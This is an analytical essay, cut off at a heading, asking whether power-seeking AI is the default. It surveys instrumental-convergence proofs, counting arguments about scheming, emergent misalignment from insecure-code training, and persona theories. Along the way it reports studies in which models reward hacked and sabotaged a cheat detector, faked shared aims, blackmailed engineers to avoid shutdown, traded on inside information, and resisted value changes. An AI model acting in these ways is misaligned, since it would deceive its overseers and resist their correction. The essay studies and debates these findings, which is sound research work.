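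Suppose a robot can accept shutdown or stay on. If it stays on, it can enter one of three rooms, where it then remains. It cares only about where it ends up.

```
start --- accept shutdown ---> off
  |
  +------ stay on -----------> room A, room B or room C
```

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. Accepting shutdown is optimal only if "off" gets the 4, which happens in 6 of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the robot does better by staying on, although none of these reward functions rewards survival itself. With 99 rooms, staying on would be optimal for 99% of the reward functions.

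The proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for room A makes staying on optimal. Turner and colleagues show that this works whenever one branch of an environment contains a copy of another. For any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

Power here means, roughly, the reward an agent can expect from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 for "off" and 3/4 for staying on, because a robot that stays on can pick the best of three rooms.

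The theorems apply to much larger environments too. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on a "game over" screen, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other situations. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score. The same reasoning can favour good behaviour. A robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase right away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

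These results cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and trained AI systems are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many other decision procedures, including imperfect ones, provided that changing a setting can redirect the system towards different outcomes. Turner applied this to trained systems in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but only insofar as a system optimises the reward function used to train it. That is a substantial condition, because training with rewards may produce a system that has useful habits but does not optimise the reward.

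A more basic limit is that "most reward functions" is a count, and nobody picks a reward function at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

### Weaker and more mixed biases

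Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. Even so, he finds much less instrumental convergence than Bostrom expects.

He first separates what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he probably won't try to become one, because it would take too long and might not work. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just delay the milk.

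Other critics of the argument also focus on this gap. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that agents have many goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. To predict catastrophe, we would have to show that an AI cared so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which often seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live in them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of his argument.

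Gallow then finds that in a single choice between two acts, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. This holds even if one act is to wipe out humanity and the other is to go on calculating digits of pi. He finds biases only when there are more than two options or when Sia makes several choices in a row.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The best of several options usually has an extreme value, and a gamble rarely does, because its value is an average over its possible results. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He doubts that this bias makes her more likely to improve her own mind, since she can't easily predict what she would do afterwards.

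Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases. Suppose she can choose either of two prizes with her present desires, but would certainly take the first with new desires. Two of her three possible futures then involve keeping her desires. If her liking for each future is an independent draw from the same distribution, she has a 2/3 chance of keeping them. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the general principle in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, roughly because an agent that has dropped a goal is no longer failing at anything it wants.

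The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day for five days and can take only one. Each prize is equally likely to be the one she wants most, so by the same arithmetic as in the robot example, there is a 4/5 chance that she will let the first one go.

However, having more choices doesn't necessarily make Sia safer. Suppose that she can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and that each time she survives she faces the same choice again, up to three rounds. She can plan to play zero, one, two or three rounds. If these four plans are equally likely, she has a 75% chance of playing at least once.

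Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim about catastrophe, and that we need evidence about the desires AI systems will actually have.

He disagrees with Turner and colleagues partly because he lets an agent care about more than they do. Their reward functions depend only on states, so the robot in the example gets the same reward for being in room A however it got there. Sia's desires can cover every detail of what happens, including her own actions, and she might dislike interrupting her work on pi. An AI with one large, distant goal, such as filling the galaxy with paperclips, would behave more like the robot, but one that cared about how it did its work might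 not. So we need to know something about an AI's goals before we can say how strongly they would converge on power.

### When power is worth having

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original idea. He also assumes random goals, and he measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about.

Tarsney proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first position. If that position widens the range of what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1. The agent will even accept a small enough risk of something bad to reach it. But real options rarely meet these conditions, because gaining one ability usually means giving up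 another.

He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents would choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two positions to choose from. In the first position, it can rule out one outcome, and the other three then have probability 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

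- An agent that is easy to please, because it minds only one of the outcomes, prefers the first position. There it can avoid the bad outcome completely, whereas in the second it would still run a 1/6 risk.
- An agent that is hard to please, because it likes only one of the outcomes, prefers the second position. There it gets what it wants half the time, instead of a third of the time.

So we can't say which position random agents would usually choose without knowing how many are easy to please.

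The main exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with almost any goals would want it, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to get it. In a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for that much control and trying to get it is dangerous, instrumental convergence helps us predict relatively little. The random-goals default is therefore most convincing for an AI that could gain such power, which is the kind of AI the displacement default describes.

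Tarsney notes that one agent can have power without taking it from another. If a group of friends ordering a pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each friend has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, as would probably be the case with people and an AI with random goals. But he gives no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

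### Two ways to count the same goals

The claim that few goals are safe gives us a probability only if we add the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. But the resulting probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

A standard example, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides of 1 cm or less. But a cube with 2 cm sides has a volume of 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with 1 cm sides has a volume of 1, so if every volume is equally likely, only one cube in eight has sides of 1 cm or less.

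Something similar happens with goals. Suppose an AI's goals are safe only if training gets ten things right, such as whether the AI values people's lives and whether it values their freedom. Each of the ten is either right or wrong. We could give equal probability to every combination, or to every possible number of things right, from zero to ten.

| What gets equal probability | Number of groups | Chance that all ten are right |
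|---|---|---|
| Each combination of right and wrong | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| Each number of things right | 11 | 9.1% |
| "Safe" and "unsafe" | 2 | 50% |

All three rows describe the same set of goals. The last is too crude to take seriously, but the first two are both reasonable, and they differ by a factor of about 93.

Those two rows also correspond to different beliefs about training. We get the first row if each of the ten things is decided by a separate toss of a fair coin. We get the second if all ten have the same unknown chance of going right, and every value of that chance is equally likely. Under the second belief, one thing going right is evidence that the others will too. Whether this is true of real AI systems depends on what they learn from human data, and we can't find it out by counting.

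Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the principle of indifference altogether. They argue that dice land on each side equally often because people made them that way, and that a die can tumble through any orientation but almost never comes to rest on a corner. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle only to the facts that explain all the others. This could justify counting goals if an AI had a separate "goal slot" and the rest of the system served whatever goal was in it.

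Belrose and Pope doubt that training would build an AI like that, because machinery that can serve any goal is less efficient than habits suited to the task. They think "goal" is mostly a label people put on patterns of behaviour. They give the example of a hospital system that uses a language model to propose operation plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Searching through many more plans probably wouldn't lead it to blackmail the hospital's managers. It would be more likely to find a plan that its scoring system wrongly rated highly, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.

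This is a good reason not to assume that every system with an internal score pursues goals in the ordinary sense. But Matthew Barnett, one of Kokotajlo's critics, replied that people will deliberately build AI systems that do, and that some of those goals will not be what the designers intended. Whether the goals are stored in a separate part of the system makes little difference to this argument.

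### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope mainly argue against a narrower claim than the random-goals default. It comes from Carlsmith's report on "scheming", which means behaving well during training in order to gain power later. One of his arguments is that only fairly specific goals would make an AI behave well in training for honest reasons, while a very wide range of long-term goals could give it a reason to pretend. If more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior, training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

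Belrose and Pope argue that the same reasoning would have predicted that neural networks never work. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right without learning the pattern behind them, and so fails on new ones. There are many more ways to overfit than to learn the pattern, because a network that overfits can give almost any answer to an example it hasn't seen.

They illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of different functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits. The share of those functions that would get even half of the remaining problems right is so small that ordinary mathematical software rounds it to zero. But trained networks can add numbers that weren't in their training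 examples.

Networks can overfit. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on new ones. Many of these bad networks had internal settings similar to those of good networks. Ordinary training still found a good network, which was right about 98.5% of the time on new examples, while the similar bad ones did little better than chance. Larger networks can represent many more bad functions, but they usually generalise better than small ones.

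Belrose and Pope conclude that we should assign a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less to scheming emerging spontaneously. Carlsmith's report had put the chance at about 25%, so their odds differ by a factor of more than 300.

In reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith argues only that when there are many ways for something to happen and we know little else, we shouldn't dismiss it. He imagines that Bob went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else about Bob, we should give a fairly high probability to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled us about the golf, but it would still seem strange to be confident that he avoided Chinese food. Carlsmith calls his own version of the argument "hazy"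 and admits that it isn't especially principled.

He agrees that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count, just as learning that Bob hated Chinese food would change our minds about the restaurant. But he doesn't think the success of neural networks shows that training disfavours schemers. A network that overfits behaves one way on its training examples and in an unrelated way elsewhere, whereas a schemer pursues the same goal throughout and changes its behaviour only because its opportunities change.

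Researchers spent decades learning to avoid overfitting, and they could detect it by testing networks on new examples. But a schemer would try to pass such tests. The record with overfitting is therefore strong evidence that training does not pick functions at random, but much weaker evidence that it gives AI systems the goals we want.

Barnett agrees with Belrose and Pope that strict counting is a very weak argument, since it assumes all goals are equally likely. He thinks even the hazy version is weak. But he objects to the words "no evidence" in their title, and he thinks putting the chance of scheming at 0.1% is much too confident given how little anyone knows about future AI systems. This seems about right, because showing that an argument for scheming is bad removes a reason to expect scheming but doesn't justify being 99.9% sure it won't happen.

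### If training is not a random draw

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares these counting arguments to one that creationists use. They count the possible sequences of a protein, estimate that only a tiny share of them do anything useful, and conclude that evolution could never have found one by chance. This ignores natural selection, which doesn't try sequences at random. Likewise, developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. They adjust the system millions of times according to how well it behaves.

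The comparison is fair to anyone who relies on counting alone, but less fair to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose own analogy is about selection. Natural selection found working proteins, but it also produced people who use contraception. They can reasonably claim that selection is good at producing whatever it rewards, and that the result may no longer match what the designer intended once circumstances change.

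To get a real probability, we would have to weight each goal by how often training produces it:

chance of a hostile goal = sum of the chances that training produces each hostile goal

If all goals were equally likely, we could find the chance of a hostile one by counting. But some goals could be far more likely than others. Only a tiny share of the functions that fit the 992 examples add numbers correctly, yet training finds them. Similarly, even a trillion possible hostile goals would hardly matter if training almost never led to any of them.

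However, the same reasoning can also support expecting a hostile AI, because a single hostile goal would be enough if training reliably produced it. Suppose human raters score an AI's answers, and the AI sometimes gets a better score by hiding a mistake than by admitting it. Training would then push it towards deceiving the raters, however rare deceptive goals are among all possible goals. Barnett thinks this is a more plausible route to scheming than anything based on counting, though he expects companies to spend money on preventing it.

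Without the random draw, the random-goals default becomes a claim about how far training misses its target, and in which direction. Researchers can study this in small systems. In one experiment, they trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one in training. This is the kind of mistake that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. But placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so the mistake wasn't mysterious or hard to correct.

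A fairly wide range of AI goals might allow humanity to survive. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so everyone on Earth could live on a tiny part of the resources available to an AI that spread through the solar system. An AI that cared about people only slightly might therefore leave them alone, as long as they were no threat to it. The range of goals that would lead to a good future is probably narrower. An AI that valued something close to human welfare, such as people reporting that they were happy, might keep everyone alive in conditions they would never have chosen.

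On this account, orthogonality and instrumental convergence still matter, but they no longer make disaster the default. Orthogonality means we can't rely on intelligence to correct a bad goal. Instrumental convergence means some mistakes would be hard to undo. The researchers could retrain the AI that ignored the coin because it had no way to stop them. A superhuman AI with a similarly mistaken goal might have a reason to prevent retraining and the means to do so, especially if it had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

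## Whether systems trained on human data inherit human dispositions

The AI that ran past the coin had learned only from a video game, whereas today's leading AI systems learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to do anything useful. People who hold the human-data default think this changes which goals we should expect. They argue that if training starts from models of human characters, it should tend to produce something recognisably human even when it goes wrong.

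### How a model could get a character from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah give the fullest account of the mechanism in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), which they published through Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They credit others with the basic idea.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict how a document continues. Predicting well often requires some understanding of the people in the document. The pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate "personas", which include real people, fictional people and robots in films.

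In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it to make the answers they like more likely. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines the model's representation of the Assistant's character. They expect training on an answer to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

If they are right, habits that go together in people should also go together in the Assistant, even if nobody trained for the connection. In one experiment they discuss, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. In another, researchers trained a model on the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

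The Assistant needn't resemble any one person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes how it could be a patchwork of fragments from many speakers and might value things nobody intended.

A strict version of the theory treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant and multiplies the odds by a Bayes factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a malicious Assistant start at 1 to 999, that a malicious programmer hides a security flaw in half of their programs, and that an honest one leaves such a flaw in 1% of theirs. One flawed program then multiplies the odds by 50, to about 1 to 20, and a second makes malice more likely than not. But if the user had asked for a flawed program, both programmers would have supplied one, so the Bayes factor would be about 1 and the odds would hardly change.

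Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong. Still, it gives the right direction for the best-known experiment on the subject.

### Insecure code and the toxic persona

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The user hadn't asked for the flaws, and the Assistant didn't mention them. On selected questions about other subjects, the trained model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did this. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment".

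The effect didn't appear in models trained on secure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it also didn't appear when the insecure code came with an educational purpose. The second comparison is more informative because this code was just as bad as the code that produced the effect, but it didn't suggest a malicious author.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice.

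Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model with a tool that separates its internal activity into 2.1 million features. They compared activity before and after the bad training, tested the 1,000 features with the most promising changes, and kept the ten that most strongly influenced misconduct. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the badly trained models behave better. Training on about 200 harmless examples undid the damage from insecure code.

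Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. When they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers, it too became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona". A score contains much less information than a written example, so they suspect that the training drew on something the model already had.

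All this is good evidence that models inherit characters from human text, but it is less reassuring about which characters they inherit. Training on a few thousand bad answers on one subject was enough to bring out a villainous character, which came from the same data as the helpful Assistant.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find the source of the toxic persona. They trained four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and the models then gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. Equivalent training on good advice produced almost none. They found features similar to the toxic persona, then searched a million web documents for the text that activated those features most. Much of that text was about villains, domination and manipulation.

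But when Vetter and colleagues trained models on those documents, the models mostly became incoherent rather than reliably malicious, even after the researchers had tidied the documents and presented them as answers to questions. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini use each document as a starting point for a new question and answer. Models trained on 1,000 of these pairs gave misaligned answers up to about 10% of the time, with little incoherence. Pairs that started from random documents had a weaker effect, producing misaligned answers about 4% of the time in the largest model, compared with 10% for the original pairs.

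This counts against a simple version of inheritance, in which a model takes on the character of whatever text it is trained on. Vetter and colleagues suggest that pretraining forms the character and later training attaches it to the Assistant's role, and that machine-written dialogue may attach it more efficiently than web pages do. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The companies don't publish their pretraining data, so the million documents were only a substitute for it. Also, a document that activates a feature didn't necessarily help create it.

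Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. We would expect this if the training brings out tendencies that are already there.

### Cheating that spread to other misconduct

These experiments used deliberately bad training data, which a sensible developer would avoid. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result from reward hacking, a fault that developers often introduce by accident. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can fail.

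MacDiarmid and colleagues took a pretrained model, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety work. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheats, it deliberately weakened the tool in about 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversations, but some misconduct on longer programming tasks remained.

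Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misconduct, even though the model still cheated. Marks and colleagues illustrate this method, called "inoculation prompting", with the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

Permission to cheat would probably not have mattered so much to a system that only maximized its score, because the cheats earned the same reward either way. Its effect makes sense if training was changing the model's picture of its own character. The study supports inheritance, but it also shows a way for inheritance to go wrong. A person who cheats knowing it is wrong may go on to do worse things, and apparently a model can learn that pattern too.

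How far the misconduct spreads seems to depend on the details. In their own test of reward hacking on programming tasks, Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad malice. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of deception and emergent misalignment read too much into models' behaviour, because their concepts are vague and their datasets and experiments aren't robust enough. Vetter and colleagues, for instance, measured misalignment with eight questions and an AI judge. I would be surprised if these weaknesses explained the whole effect, given how many groups have reproduced it, but they are a reason not to take the exact percentages too seriously.

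### What models prefer when they have to choose

Researchers can also look for inherited dispositions by asking models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took 500 possible states of the world and had 23 models choose between many pairs of them. The states included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. For each model, they then looked for a single ranking that would explain its choices.

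The larger models had surprisingly consistent preferences. In the largest, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that this consistency holds across translation into seven languages and changes of wording.

Some of the preferences look human. The larger models discounted future money roughly as people do, steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Models' rankings also became more alike as the models got larger, even across companies, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because their pretraining data overlaps. Reassuringly, the larger models tended to give lower rankings than the smaller ones did to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force.

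It is less clear whether other preferences come from human data. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed. People are often partial to their own group and attached to their values, but few would endorse that trade between American and Japanese lives. That preference might come from a mixture of human prejudices that no one person holds, or from an accident of training.

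It's also unclear how much these preferences matter. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should never choose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in only 41% of the comparisons, or 59% when it could reason first. A smaller version of GPT-5.4 reached 74% with reasoning, so coherence didn't simply grow with size. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure.

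In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently, then gave the models writing and translation tasks in an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Blinded judges chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

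The models could do better work, since their output won 76.8% of comparisons when they were simply urged to try harder. They did worse work when the prize was plainly harmful. So some dispositions, such as reluctance to help with harm, do affect what models do, but the preferences they rank on a questionnaire may not. Models trained on human data may therefore have learned to describe human preferences without acquiring the motivation that usually goes with them.

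### The claim that alignment comes by default

Optimists think the general pattern is already clear enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety in December 2025, argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining, and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. He is "fairly convinced" of this. He sees each generation of models getting better at doing what its developers intended, contrary to the classic fear that stronger training would make AI systems pursue whatever crude measure their developers rewarded.

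He also thinks that some famous examples of misconduct show models trying to please people. In one test, an AI trader made an illegal trade on inside information after its managers stressed how much they depended on it. Garriga-Alonso believes the model took this as a hint. When the instructions clearly discouraged or encouraged such conduct, the rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% or rose to nearly 100%. He adds that models' written reasoning is mostly honest, and that nobody had seen them scheme to take over the world. (He wrote this before the break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.)

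His reading of the trading test seems right, but an employee who breaks the law on a hint from the boss isn't very reassuring. Breaking the law on a hint is a human failing, and a more powerful system that shared it could do more damage.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more optimistic. He cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that models inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining. But he puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, so he evidently doesn't think this inheritance guarantees a good outcome.

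Much of the criticism comes from people who mostly accept the optimists' account of current models but doubt that it will hold for much more capable ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned". Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, expects many current methods to break down once models are superhuman.

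### Predicting people without being like them

In a 2023 post called "GPTs are predictors, not imitators", Yudkowsky argued that a model trained on human text needn't resemble a human. A scientist who writes up an experiment only has to record the result, but a model that predicts the paper has to work out what the result was. Predicting what people write is therefore harder than being one of them, and a model that can do it may work differently from a human mind and lack the motives of the people whose writing it predicts.

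People who share this worry often draw the language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. In this picture, the mask is the Assistant and the monster has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which the model is something like an operating system that runs the Assistant but, like the laws of physics, has no goals. They don't claim to know which view is right.

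Their main reply to the shoggoth is that training tends to reuse what the model has already learned. A pretrained model can already simulate characters who pursue goals, so adapting one is easier than building a new agent from nothing. Some evidence from inside models supports this. Researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it represents helpful, professional humans. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that pretrained models encode emotions just as well as post-trained ones do. But as Yudkowsky points out, a model can represent anger accurately without being angry.

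Behaviour outside conversations may be more informative. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, the model treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. If a hidden agent were in charge, we might expect some sign of its goals when the Assistant is absent.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that announced a coin flip, in which heads meant an easy problem about dice and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water. The message broke off before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was completing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Across many such cases, the pretrained version was close to even, so post-training had given the model preferences that also affected text outside the Assistant's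 turns. This could be read as some support for the "shoggoth" view, in which the model has goals of its own behind the Assistant persona, but the preferences here were the Assistant's own and fairly decent.

Yudkowsky is right that learning to predict people doesn't guarantee a humanlike agent. But developers then turn the predictor into an agent, and so far they seem to have done this largely by adapting human characters. Some of the resemblance to humans is also deliberate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly, so a warm manner alone is weak evidence of an inherited disposition.

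### Whether reinforcement learning washes the inheritance out

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human data. Programs have reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by playing against themselves, starting from random play. If companies train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, the human characters the models learned from human text might gradually stop influencing their behaviour.

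In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls some signs of trouble when companies first scaled up reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often gamed the tests on programming tasks, o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. He nevertheless thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions corresponding to character traits appeared within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed them but didn't erase them. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. They also say that their theory did not seem to get worse at predicting Claude's behaviour during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training.

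This is decent evidence about the systems of 2025 and early 2026. But Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training will give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't come from any character. They think this might happen if developers train AI on tasks unlike anything people do, such as directly running hundreds of factories at once.

Human training data is a weaker guide to the dispositions of superhuman AI, because no human text records thinking at that level. A system might become superhuman by combining what many people know, or by thinking faster, and stay fairly human in character. But if it becomes superhuman mainly by trial and error, we will have the least reason to expect human dispositions in the systems we most want to predict.

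### Human vices

Human writing is also full of deceit, cruelty and abuse of power. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Human dispositions would be enough to explain this, since a frightened person with a compromising email might do the same.

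Defenders of the default can reply that developers select a character by rewarding honest and helpful answers, so they should end up with one that is better than average. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* considers a choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a typical human would want, and finds the choice close. Developers can also improve the set of characters they select from. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data made the resulting assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

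This answers the objection for ordinary conduct. But we generally judge people's characters by how they behave among equals, and a superhuman AI might have no equals.

### A human character with superhuman power

Whether AI systems inherit human dispositions is a separate question from whether a human disposition would be safe with superhuman power. Much of the optimism comes from evidence about inheritance, but the forecast needs both:

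chance of a safe outcome = (chance of inheritance × chance that an inherited character is safe) + (chance of no inheritance × chance that the alternative is safe)

Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will inherit a human character, but gives such a character only a 50% chance of being safe with that much power. The first part of the sum is then 45%, and complete certainty about inheritance would raise it only to 50%.

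It is unclear from history how often people can be trusted with great power. George Washington gave up command of his army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797. Maximilien Robespierre argued for abolishing the death penalty in 1791, but within three years he was helping to direct the Terror, in which French courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death. Someone who had studied his speeches would have learned a lot about his values but still badly mispredicted what he would do.

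Robespierre also needed other people to carry out his orders, and he fell when enough of them turned against him. Most rulers have faced this limit, and death eventually ends any ruler's power. An AI system might not need people's cooperation for long, and it could run as a million copies with the same character. If that character had a serious flaw, the copies would probably share it. A flaw that appeared only once the system had power might not show up in any test beforehand.

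On the other hand, an AI could lack some of the motives that make powerful people dangerous. It needn't fear old age, favour its children or enjoy humiliating rivals, unless it learned these motives from human data. Developers can also train in traits that are rare in people, such as comfort with being switched off. But these would all be differences from humans, so the assumption that AIs inherit human dispositions from their training data gives no reason to expect them.

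### The extraordinary claim

Under this default, an AI trained on human text ending up with a wholly alien goal would be very surprising. Training would have to create a new source of motivation even though many human ones were already available, and the new one would have to override the rest. The number of possible alien goals doesn't make this more likely if training starts so close to human characters. An ambitious, resentful or self-righteous AI would be much less surprising, and could still take power from people.

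Even a goal that seems alien can have a human source. Marks and colleagues report that they asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this, and think the model probably took it from the stories people tell about AI.

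## Whether greater intelligence brings greater benevolence

A person who noticed that they wanted nothing but paperclips could ask whether paperclips were worth wanting. People who hold the benevolence default expect a superhuman AI to ask the same question about its own goals and to answer it better than we could. If they are right, developers' choice of goals for an AI matters much less, because the AI would correct bad goals.

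There are three independent arguments that greater intelligence brings greater benevolence. The philosophical argument is that reason can discover moral truths, and that anyone who grasps them will want to act on them, so a better reasoner acts better. The strategic argument is that more intelligent agents see more of the gains from cooperation. The statistical argument is that intelligence and good conduct are correlated in the cases we know.

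### Moral truths and a better reasoner

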